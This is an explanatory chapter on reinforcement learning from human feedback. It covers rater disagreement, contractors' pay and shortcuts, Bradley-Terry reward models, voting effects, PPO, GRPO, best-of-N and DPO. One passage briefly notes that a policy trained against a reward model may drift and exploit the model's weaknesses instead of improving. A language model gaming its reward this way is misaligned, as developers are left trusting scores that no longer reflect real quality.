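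*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, provides data for comparing the two explanations. The project's labellers agreed with each other, and with the researchers, 72% of the time. When the researchers took the majority vote of three labellers, agreement with their own choices rose to 77%. It should have risen to 78% if everyone, including the researchers, made independent mistakes 17% of the time, and stayed at 72% if the disagreements were all about taste. So most of the disagreement about summaries looks like error. The researchers also agreed with each other on 65% to 80% of comparisons at first, but on about 95% of those they had discussed, though some of them may have just given in.

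Raters have a fairly clear standard for judging a summary, because it can leave out or misstate something important. Advice, humour and politics have no such standard, so real disagreement is probably more common there. Experts can also disagree often. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that radiologists make errors in 3–5% of their daily work, yet disagree with each other nearly 25% of the time on certain tasks.

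Averaging works well against random mistakes but also discards real disagreement. If 60 out of 100 people prefer a blunt answer and 40 a gentle one, the majority label is "blunt", which leaves out the preference of the other 40. Keeping the 60–40 split is better, but it still doesn't show whether the 40 have anything in common, such as a language or an illness. Average scores can lose even more information. An answer that everyone rates 4 out of 7 has the same average as one that half the raters give a 1 and the other half a 7, so a reward model trained on the averages can't recover the difference.

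More sophisticated averaging doesn't necessarily help. Beyer and colleagues got better image labels by estimating how often each rater was wrong and weighting the votes accordingly. This makes sense when there is a correct answer, such as whether a photo shows a feather boa. For matters of taste, the same method would treat people with unusual preferences as unreliable.

### Three ways to collect comparisons

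Three well-known collections of comparisons handle these problems differently. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's early dataset for training a helpful and harmless assistant. Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by visitors' votes. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced the third, Community Alignment.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
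| Raters | Crowdworkers | Volunteers | Annotators in five countries |
| Prompts | Written by the rater for the task | Written by the rater | Include 2,582 that at least ten people rated |
| Answers | Two from Anthropic's models | Two from models whose names are hidden | Deliberately varied |
| Ties | Not allowed | "Tie" or "both are bad" | |

For the HH-RLHF dataset, crowdworkers talked to the model as if they were its users and chose between two replies. A worker who makes up a question about a tax return doesn't have to file that return, so they have to imagine which reply a real user would find more helpful.

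Visitors to Chatbot Arena can ask two models something they want to know and vote on the answers. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the site chooses the models and reveals their names only after the vote, so that a model's reputation can't influence the visitor. The site started in May 2023 and had collected over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). Chiang, Zheng and colleagues found in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the votes agreed well with experts' votes. However, people who visit such a site for fun may not want the same things as other users, and someone who asks out of curiosity may not be able to tell whether the answer is true.

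Visitors write their own prompts, so two of them rarely judge the same pair of answers, which makes it hard to tell mistakes from disagreement in their votes. In Community Alignment, many prompts have ten or more raters. If one answer were better and each rater picked it 83% of the time, ten raters would split five to five on only about 1.4% of prompts. Frequent even splits would therefore be good evidence of real disagreement.

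A language model tends to give similar answers when someone asks it the same question several times. If every answer to "What should I do with my bonus?" recommends saving it, a rater who would rather give it away can't express that preference. For Community Alignment, the researchers therefore deliberately generated answers that differ from each other. The dataset includes Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, which makes it easier to study one person's preferences.

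### Who does the work in 2026

AI companies rarely hire raters directly and mostly use contractors recruited by firms such as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI. According to an internal document cited in Cox's second report, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (2026), OpenAI's projects can include more than 10,000 contractors. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

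Pay varies widely. Mercor told CBS News that the AI training jobs it recruits for pay $105 an hour on average (*Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*). It offers generalists $50 an hour and psychiatry experts up to $350. Project Lily reportedly pays over $50 an hour, and HREF paid its raters $16.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union Communications Workers of America, describes the lower end of the market using a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for waiting. At $15 an hour, someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid ones earns about $11.75 an hour once waiting time is counted. The survey is small, comes from an organisation that campaigns for these workers,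 and includes other kinds of data work, such as rating search results. It doesn't contradict Mercor's figures, which include highly paid specialists and don't show how many hours of work people get.

Time limits affect the ratings more directly than pay does. More than half of the surveyed workers who were given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A contractor for a leading AI lab told bianet, a Turkey-based news site, that the client had drastically cut the time per task and withheld pay for any that took longer. She said the number of workers tripled, and her hours fell from twenty a week to three in her last two weeks. This is only one anonymous account, but it shows how a careful rater could go unpaid.

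Some raters turn to AI to keep up. OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use it for their ratings, and two of the three Cox interviewed said people had lost their jobs for doing so. One said it happened "all the time". Another admitted to using AI and showed him what they said was their termination letter. Mercor says it immediately removes anyone it catches. A fourth contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one.

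Cox's reports are based on leaked documents and a few anonymous accounts. They show that OpenAI's rules forbid AI-written ratings and make it likely that some contractors break those rules. They don't show how many do, and Cox doesn't say that the fourth contractor worked on OpenAI's projects.

### Random, hurried and AI-written ratings

The damage from bad ratings depends on whether the errors point in the same direction. In the following example, with invented numbers, careful raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time, and 40% of all raters are not careful.

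| How the other 40% choose | Votes for the better answer |
|---|---|
| Carefully, like everyone else | 80% |
| At random | 68% |
| The opposite of what they think is right | 56% |
| The longer answer, when the shorter one is better | 48% |

Random choices make the data noisier, so a developer would need almost three times as many ratings to be equally sure of the result, but the better answer still wins. Deliberate sabotage does twice as much harm, although it can't reverse the result unless saboteurs make up more than half of the raters. The fourth contractor doubted that their choices made much difference because hundreds of others were rating too. They may be right about everyday questions, but one saboteur matters a lot on a specialised topic with only three raters.

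Hurried raters are the greater danger in this example because they all make the same mistake. They are likely to judge an answer by what they can see at a glance, such as its length, formatting or opening sentence. Lambert lists all three as known biases in preference data. Adding more hurried raters wouldn't help, and a model trained on their choices would learn to write longer answers.

AI-written ratings are harder to detect. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong language models agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. A contractor who copies a model's ratings could therefore pass any check that compares raters with one another. OpenAI's reviewers look for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI and suspiciously fast work. If many contractors use the same model, its biases will show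 up in all their ratings and look like a consensus.

AI can still improve the data if people check its suggestions. When GPT-4o disagreed with trained annotators on a set of difficult images, the annotators accepted its answer in about half of the cases. They had been right in the other half, which a contractor who copied GPT-4o would have got wrong.

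## Turning comparisons between answers into a reward model

As the Canberra example showed, the loss in supervised fine-tuning doesn't distinguish a bad answer from a good one that is worded differently from the labelled example. A rater who compares "The capital is Canberra" with "Sydney" marks one of them as worse. The model can write both answers, so comparisons can target the mistakes it actually makes, and the rater only has to recognise a good answer, not write one.

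People can't rate every answer a model produces during reinforcement learning, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a rater would choose. Once trained, it can score any answer.

### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Researchers had tried reinforcement learning from human rankings before, but only on fairly simple tasks. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made it work with deep networks. In their best-known demonstration, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, which are easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. Three processes ran at the same time:

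1. The robot moved around, and reinforcement learning adjusted the network controlling it to get higher scores from the current reward model.
2. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip that looked more like a backflip.
3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do repeated backflips from about 900 human comparisons. Making the comparisons took a person less than an hour, while the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

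The researchers rated the backflips themselves. Contractors rated most of the eight more conventional robot tasks. They got one or two sentences of instructions and took 3–5 seconds per pair. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the racing game Enduro, human feedback worked better than the actual game score, probably because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. In Qbert, the system never got past the first level.

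Christiano and colleagues used comparisons because they found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them. On the robot tasks, comparisons also worked much better than scores when a program supplied error-free feedback. The researchers suggest this was because the true rewards varied so much in size that their values were hard to predict. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only part of the task, because the comparisons included none of the behaviour that emerged later.

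### From choices to scores

To learn scores from choices, a reward model needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

This is the softmax function from the cat, dog and fox example, applied to two scores. The loss is again minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice.

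| Score gap, r(A) − r(B) | Predicted share choosing A | Loss if the rater chose A | Loss if the rater chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 1.313 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 5.007 |

At a gap of 1, each choice of A pushes the gap up with a strength of 0.27, and each choice of B pushes it down with a strength of 0.73. If 73% of raters choose A, these pushes almost cancel, and the loss is lowest at a gap of ln(0.73/0.27), about 0.995.

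The size of the gap therefore depends on the share of raters who prefer A, not on how strongly they prefer it. If every rater finds A very slightly better, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and only limited training or a penalty on large scores stops the gap from growing. If 73% of raters find A vastly better and the rest prefer the other answer, the gap that minimizes the loss is still about 1.

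A single careless click can produce a large loss when the two scores are far apart, as the last row of the table shows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability of either choice then never drops below 5%, and the loss never exceeds 3.0. They counted a tie as half a choice for each clip, which moves the two scores closer together.

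Only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so the comparisons can't determine the overall level of the scores, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. Raters of chatbots normally compare answers to the same prompt, so the level could even differ from prompt to prompt. If a poem scores 5 and some tax advice scores 3, the poem isn't necessarily better, and neither is necessarily good.

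The formula also forces the scores to be consistent. If A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, then A scores 2 more than C. The model then has to predict that 88% of raters prefer A to C, but the real share may be different.

A reward model is usually a modified language model. According to Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers typically add a small layer that turns the activations at the last token of an answer into a single number. They then train the model on pairs of answers, normally going through the data only once to avoid overfitting.

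### Which trait earned the choice

Two answers usually differ in many ways, and the rater's choice doesn't show which difference mattered. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. A person would guess that the student likes small classes, not universities that come early in the alphabet. Without this common sense built in, a Bradley-Terry model treats every difference as an equally plausible reason for the choice.

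A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a reward model has only two features, correctness (1 or 0) and length in hundreds of words, and both weights start at 0. A rater prefers a correct answer of 400 words to a wrong one of 100 words, so the answers differ by 1 in correctness and by 3 in length. The model initially gives each answer a 0.5 probability of being preferred. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on correctness therefore rises by 0.05 and the weight on length by 0.15. A wrong answer of 400 words now scores 0.60, higher than the 0.20 for a correct answer of 100 words.

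Comparisons in which a short, correct answer beats a long, wrong one would fix this if the dataset contained enough of them. This is the same problem as with waterbirds in front of water. It gets worse if raters favour long answers, because length then predicts their choices even on held-out data. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) cites evidence that reward models pick up surface features such as length.

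A list of the traits that a reward model rewards would be useful. In earlier work, Movva and colleagues (2025) looked for such traits in existing datasets of human judgments. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead ask a language model why someone might choose each option, then group the reasons into a few named dimensions. For chatbot answers, the dimensions included conciseness, structure, clarity, depth, emotional resonance and how easily a reader could act on the answer.

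This list gives plausible reasons but doesn't measure what raters or reward models prefer. Its 15 dimensions captured only about 6% of the variation between chatbot answers, as measured by a text-embedding model, while the dimensions for moral dilemmas, films and wines captured 15–17%. The chatbot dimensions also overlapped more than those for the other subjects.

Developers usually measure a reward model's accuracy as the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the rater's chosen answer higher. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) reports 72.6% for a model trained on the helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where guessing would get 50%. Newer reward models can start from stronger language models, so this figure isn't a good estimate of their accuracy.

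But even a perfect reward model can't reach 100% accuracy, because raters disagree. In the earlier example, raters agree on 72% of comparisons. If all the disagreements come from mistakes, a model that always recognises the better answer would score 83%. If they all come from differences in taste that divide raters evenly, no model that ignores who is rating can score more than 72%. An accuracy in the seventies could therefore mean that a model is mediocre or that it is nearly as good as the data allow.

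### One score for people who disagree

A reward model gives each answer one score, even if people have different preferences. For example, if 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then most raters prefer A to both B and C. But if raters compare all three pairs equally often, the reward model scores B highest. The loss is lowest when the scores are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

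| Comparison | Raters' choices | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A preferred to B | 60% | 42% |
| A preferred to C | 60% | 78% |
| B preferred to C | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts each answer's average win rate exactly, even though its prediction for every pair is wrong. This happens because training adjusts each answer's score until its predicted total wins equal its actual total. The average win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C, so B gets the highest score. A would score highest if C were left out, but B beats C every time, and those wins raise B's score even though they have nothing to do with whether people prefer B to A.

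Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and all pairs compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their average win rate. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot. The researchers call anything that influences a choice but isn't part of the reward model's input "hidden context". It includes who the rater is, what instructions they had and whether they were tired.

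*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this kind of training as implicit voting, and notes that the Borda count can reject an option that beats every other one head to head. That can be acceptable. In the example, B is a reasonable compromise because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of raters consider A the worst answer. Developers who choose the standard loss are also choosing a voting rule, perhaps without realising it.

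The comparison with voting has limits. An election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an endless variety of answers, which change as training continues. The developer also decides which answers raters compare. If raters compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs, the reward model would rank A first, even if every rater's preferences stayed the same.

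Raters could also manipulate the result. If the 60% who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, the average win rates would be 0.6 for A, 0.5 for C and 0.4 for B, so A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences, as voters do under the Borda count.

With only two options, the reward model learns to score the majority's choice higher, even if the minority would gain far more from the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college and could mention Pell Grants, which support low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of its users are well off and find the information slightly annoying, losing 1 unit of utility each, while the other 20% gain 50 units each. Mentioning the grants then produces an average gain of 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 units per user. But 80% of the comparisons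 favour leaving the grants out, so the reward model learns to score that answer higher.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because comparisons don't record how much anyone gains or loses. Numerical ratings could make this possible if everyone used the same scale, but then a few people with extreme opinions could outweigh everyone else.

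Random mistakes are less of a problem, because the reward model usually still ranks answers correctly if raters' errors are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer. A single score may therefore work well for summaries, where OpenAI's data suggest that disagreement is mostly error, but not for advice or politics.

### Scores with a spread, and separate models

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should output a distribution of scores for each answer instead of one number. In one version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

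Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large standard deviation indicates that something the model can't see, such as the rater's identity, strongly affects how people judge the answer. Unlike ordinary uncertainty, this spread doesn't disappear with more data.

A developer can then be cautious and score each answer by the low end of its distribution. Suppose a refusal has a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a helpful but dangerous answer has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The dangerous answer scores higher on average, but at the 1st percentile it scores −3.7, compared with −1.2 for the refusal.

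The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They trained reward models on these comparisons, then gave them pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, with one safe answer and one harmful answer in each pair. The distributions in the table use fixed score levels instead of a normal curve.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
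|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of the distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, low end of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution alone didn't help, since its average did worse than the ordinary score on both measures. The improvement came from the caution, which didn't reduce accuracy on helpfulness any further. The experiment tested only the reward models' scores, and the researchers didn't train a chatbot on them.

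If developers know where each comparison came from, they could instead train separate reward models, such as one for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and decide explicitly how to combine them. They could also train a model for each group of people if the data record each rater's group. In the example with three answers, two models would represent the 60% and the 40% perfectly, but someone would still have to choose between A and B if everyone has to get the same answer.

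If each user can get a different answer, a developer could fit a model to each person, but one person provides very few choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried fitting personal models for about 900 participants, who each made 20 choices, either between films or between responses to moral dilemmas. Models restricted to ten named dimensions, such as a film's humour or suspense, predicted held-out choices 7–8 percentage points more accurately than models restricted to ten random dimensions. They did at least about as well as models restricted to ten dimensions that a standard statistical method had picked to capture as much variation as possible.

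Some participants could also confirm or delete the model's guesses about why they had made a choice. This improved predictions by 4.5 points for the moral dilemmas, but not for films. The film participants still preferred the resulting descriptions of their taste, so people liking such a description isn't good evidence that it's accurate. The study didn't test choices between chatbot answers.

### Raters with limited attention

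Raters can make misleading choices even if they all want the same thing. Checking an answer takes effort, and some differences take much more effort to notice than others. Xing models this by writing the log-odds of a choice, meaning the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B, as

η + β × Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in quality that the rater would find after thinking it through. The attention factor β is large if the difference is easy to see and close to 0 if it is hard to see. The default η covers influences unrelated to quality, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which β is always 1 and η is always 0.

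When raters split evenly between two answers, the answers may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that raters rarely notice, such as avoiding a subtle error. A Bradley-Terry model gives the answers similar scores in both cases.

Uneven attention can also put answers in the wrong order. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true qualities of 2, 1 and 0. The difference between B and C is obvious, while A's advantages are hard to see. The percentages below are for one strength of this effect.

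| Comparison | True difference | Attention factor | Raters who choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.1 | 55% |
| B and C | 1 | 1 | 73% |

This time the raters all agree about what makes an answer good, and the majority is right about every pair. The reward model still ranks B first, with scores of about 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C. As with the two groups of raters, this is because B has the highest average win rate, at 59% against 55% for A.

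More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't fix the order, because the choices only show the combined effect of attention, quality and defaults. A 55% majority could result from a difference of 0.2 with an attention factor of 1, or from a difference of 2 with a factor of 0.1. Xing also calculates a lower limit on the number of ratings a developer needs just to find out which of two answers is better. With a known attention factor and an error rate of at most 5%, the developer needs at least 4 ratings for B and C, and at least 82 for A and B. A simple majority vote would need more, about 11 and 270. When a difference is hard to see, halving raters' attention roughly quadruples the number of ratings required.

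Xing analysed 15,001 real votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena to check whether one score per model could explain them. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was inconsistent with any set of scores, compared with the 2.5% that chance alone would produce. The excess was statistically significant but reduced predictive accuracy very little, and it became weaker when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model. It could also have arisen because the votes combine many different prompts and voters, so it suggests but doesn't prove that limited attention was the cause.

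Response times might help to distinguish comparisons that were close from those in which the rater overlooked a difference. Xing used an existing dataset in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the right answer was known. Some people were six times as sensitive to the same difference as others. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The response time contained some information about the size of the difference, while a single choice contained almost none.

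Xing suggests that companies record how long raters take. It is unclear how well this would work for chatbot answers, because a rater who overlooks a false claim might choose as quickly and confidently as one who sees an obvious difference.

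## Training a language model against the reward model

A reward model can score answers but can't write them, so developers use its scores to adjust the weights of a language model that writes the answers, so that its answers improve. In reinforcement learning, this language model is called the policy. For a prompt x, it gives every possible answer y a probability π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The reward r(x, y) is the reward model's score for the complete answer. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning, usually taken after supervised fine-tuning.

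Developers could simply train the policy to get the highest average reward. But a reward model has learned only from the kinds of answers that raters compared, and its scores become less reliable for other kinds. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that the policy may drift far from the reference model and exploit these weaknesses instead of improving. Developers therefore usually maximise

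average reward − b × KL divergence from the reference model.

The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over answers sampled from the policy. It is 0 if the two models are identical, and it grows as the policy assigns more probability to answers that the reference model rarely gives. The number b is the amount of reward subtracted for each unit of divergence.

### The ideal solution

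If training could set the probability of every answer separately, the best policy would be

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / b) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward / b).

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With b = 1, the products are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, 0.3 × 2.718 = 0.815 and 0.2 × 7.389 = 1.478. Dividing each product by their total, 2.793, gives the new probabilities.

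| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0 |
| b = 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| b = 0.5 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.76 | 0.92 |

No other policy does better, because each answer's reward minus its share of the penalty, b × ln(π / π_ref), is the same. With b = 1, this difference is 0 − ln(0.179/0.5) = 1.03 for A, 1 − ln(0.292/0.3) = 1.03 for B and 2 − ln(0.529/0.2) = 1.03 for C, so moving probability from one answer to another gains nothing. A policy that always gave answer C would have an average reward of 2 but a KL divergence of 1.61, for a total of 0.39, which is worse than the unchanged reference model's 0.70.

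The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, but a rare answer needs a much higher reward than the others to become common. With b = 1, an answer with a reference probability of one in a million has to score about 13.8 more than all the others to reach 50%. In the ideal case, then, feedback only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give.

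In practice, the policy can learn only from the answers it samples. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, the policy produced 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt. A high-reward answer with a probability of 1% has only about an 8% chance of appearing among eight samples, and if it doesn't appear, its reward has no effect.

Repeated updates can also take a policy further than this suggests. Once training has made an unusual first step common, the policy starts to sample continuations that it almost never reached before, and training can reinforce those too. After many rounds, the policy may write long answers that the reference model would almost never have written, even though the policy could already sample each step when training reinforced it.

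The policy also can't adjust each answer separately, because all prompts share the same weights. A change that improves one answer may worsen an unrelated one, or improve answers to prompts outside the training data. For example, InstructGPT could follow instructions in French even though over 96% of its data was in English, but it sometimes replied in English.

Developers often choose a b so small that the formula gives extreme results. InstructGPT used b = 0.02. At that value, if one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, which corresponds to 73% of raters preferring it, its odds against the other answer are multiplied by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. With a penalty this weak, when developers stop training can matter as much as the penalty.

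### Learning from sampled answers

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model. With K2-Horizon's vocabulary, there are about 10⁵⁴ possible answers of just ten tokens. Developers therefore approach the ideal policy step by step, using a policy gradient:

1. Sample an answer from the policy.
2. Score it with the reward model and subtract the penalty, b × ln(π / π_ref).
3. Subtract a baseline, such as the average score. The result is the advantage, which is positive for answers that are better than average.
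4. Move the weights in the direction that raises ln π(y|x), multiplied by the advantage.

The last step updates the model as in supervised fine-tuning, with the model's own answer as the label, except that the advantage sets the size and direction of the update. If the advantage is negative, the update makes the answer less likely.

In the example with three answers, the average reward is 0.7, so the advantages are −0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and 1.3 for C. The policy samples A most often, so the average push on each answer's score is its advantage times its probability: −0.35, 0.09 and 0.26. If the policy has one adjustable score per answer and the learning rate is 1, a single average step changes the probabilities to 0.375, 0.349 and 0.276, and the average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.90. (The penalty has no effect on this first step, because the policy still equals the reference model.)

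Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update, but it makes individual updates vary much less. This matters because comparisons don't determine the overall level of a reward model's scores. If every score were 100 points higher, an update without a baseline would strongly reinforce whichever answer the policy sampled, even the worst one. The errors would cancel only over a huge number of samples.

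### PPO

Generating long answers takes a lot of computation, so developers want to use each batch of samples for more than one update. For InstructGPT, OpenAI sampled 512 answers at a time and divided them into eight mini-batches. The policy was updated after each mini-batch, so by the eighth it had changed seven times since it generated the answers.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, keeps such updates from going too far. For each token, it calculates the ratio ρ between the token's current probability and its probability when the policy sampled it. It then maximises

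min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where A is the token's advantage and the clip function cuts ρ off at the two limits. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy sampled it. If its advantage is positive, the push on it stops once the probability reaches 0.12. If its advantage is negative, the push stops at 0.08. When an update has moved the token the wrong way, the push continues, so that later updates can correct the mistake.

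Clipping doesn't replace the KL penalty, because it limits the change since the last batch of samples, not the total distance from the reference model. If a token's probability rose by 20% with every batch, it would go from 0.10 to 0.62 in ten batches.

PPO normally also trains a value model, which estimates the policy's expected reward given the prompt and the tokens so far. This estimate provides a baseline for every token. If the value model estimates a reward of 0.8 after "The capital of Australia is" and −1 after "Sydney", then most of the penalty for the bad answer falls on "Sydney" and little on the words before it. OpenAI started InstructGPT's value model from a copy of the reward model. The disadvantage of adding a value model is that training requires four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model.

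### GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the value model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the group itself provides the baseline:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group.

If four answers have rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training then raises the probability of the last answer and lowers that of the first, usually with PPO's clipping.

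GRPO suits rewards learned from comparisons, because a reward model's scores may be higher overall for some prompts than for others, and this difference cancels out within a group. But every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training on a good answer also reinforces any bad sentence in it. Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small differences. Rewards of 0.9, 1, 1 and 1.1 produce the same advantages as 0, 1, 1 and 2, even though the smaller gaps may just be errors in the reward model. If all the answers score the same, the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

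### Best-of-N

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which doesn't change the policy's weights. The policy writes N answers, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In the example with three answers and N = 4, the user gets answer C if at least one of the four samples is C, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59. The user gets A only if all four samples are A, which has a probability of 0.06, and gets B with the remaining probability of 0.35.

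Best-of-N gets an average reward of 1.53, at a KL divergence of 0.56 from the reference model. The ideal policy with the same KL divergence would reach 1.55, so best-of-N does almost as well here without any training. Once deployed, however, the model has to generate four answers for every one that a user sees. Developers can avoid this by fine-tuning the model on the winning answers.

Best-of-N also shows how much the results depend on the original model. If that model gives a particular excellent answer 1% of the time, 16 samples will include it only about 15% of the time, however good the reward model is.

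### Direct preference optimisation

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, it starts from the ideal solution and solves it for the reward:

r(x, y) = b × ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + b × ln Z(x).

The last term can't be computed, but it is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term drops out:

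P(A preferred to B) = σ(b × ln(π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − b × ln(π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x))).

Everything on the right comes from the policy and the reference model. The loss is the same as for a reward model, and backpropagation can lower it directly. The policy now has an implied reward, which measures how much more likely it makes an answer than the reference model does. In the example with b = 1, the implied rewards of C and A are ln(0.529/0.2) = 0.97 and ln(0.179/0.5) = −1.03, which differ by 2, as the original rewards do.

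*Direct Preference Optimization* reports that its method did as well as or better than existing ones, including PPO, with hardly any tuning. The method also takes much less computation, because it needs no separate reward model and doesn't sample answers during training.

The equivalence to reinforcement learning assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and that training finds the ideal policy. With a limited set of comparisons, the loss depends only on how training changes the probability of one answer in each pair relative to the other, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. For example, if training halves the probability of the preferred answer and divides that of the other by 20, the loss for b = 0.1 drops from 0.693 to 0.585. The lost probability goes to other answers, which raters may never have compared. *Direct Preference Optimization*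 left open how well the method works on unfamiliar prompts and answers compared with a separate reward model.

### Fresh answers or a fixed dataset

In its original form, DPO learns from a fixed dataset of comparisons. PPO and GRPO are on-policy, meaning that the policy keeps generating new answers and learns from their scores. DPO can also run on-policy in rounds. In each round, the current policy generates two answers to each prompt, a rater or reward model picks the better one, and the policy trains on these new comparisons.

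*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why fresh answers can help. Suppose the reference model writes the kind of answer people want only once in a thousand attempts. Most comparisons are then between two poor answers and reveal little about good ones. Even a small improvement makes good answers more common, which makes the next round of comparisons more informative, and so on. The "coverage" in the title measures how well a model's own answers reveal the differences that matter for the ideal policy.

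Let C be a number that is large when coverage is poor, R a limit on how far the ideal policy may be from the reference model, and ε the remaining error. Ignoring constants and some logarithms, Kim and colleagues show that a fixed dataset written by the reference model needs C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs about ln(R/ε) rounds, each with the larger of C and R²/ε² comparisons. For C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, the fixed dataset needs a million comparisons and on-policy training needs about 40,000.

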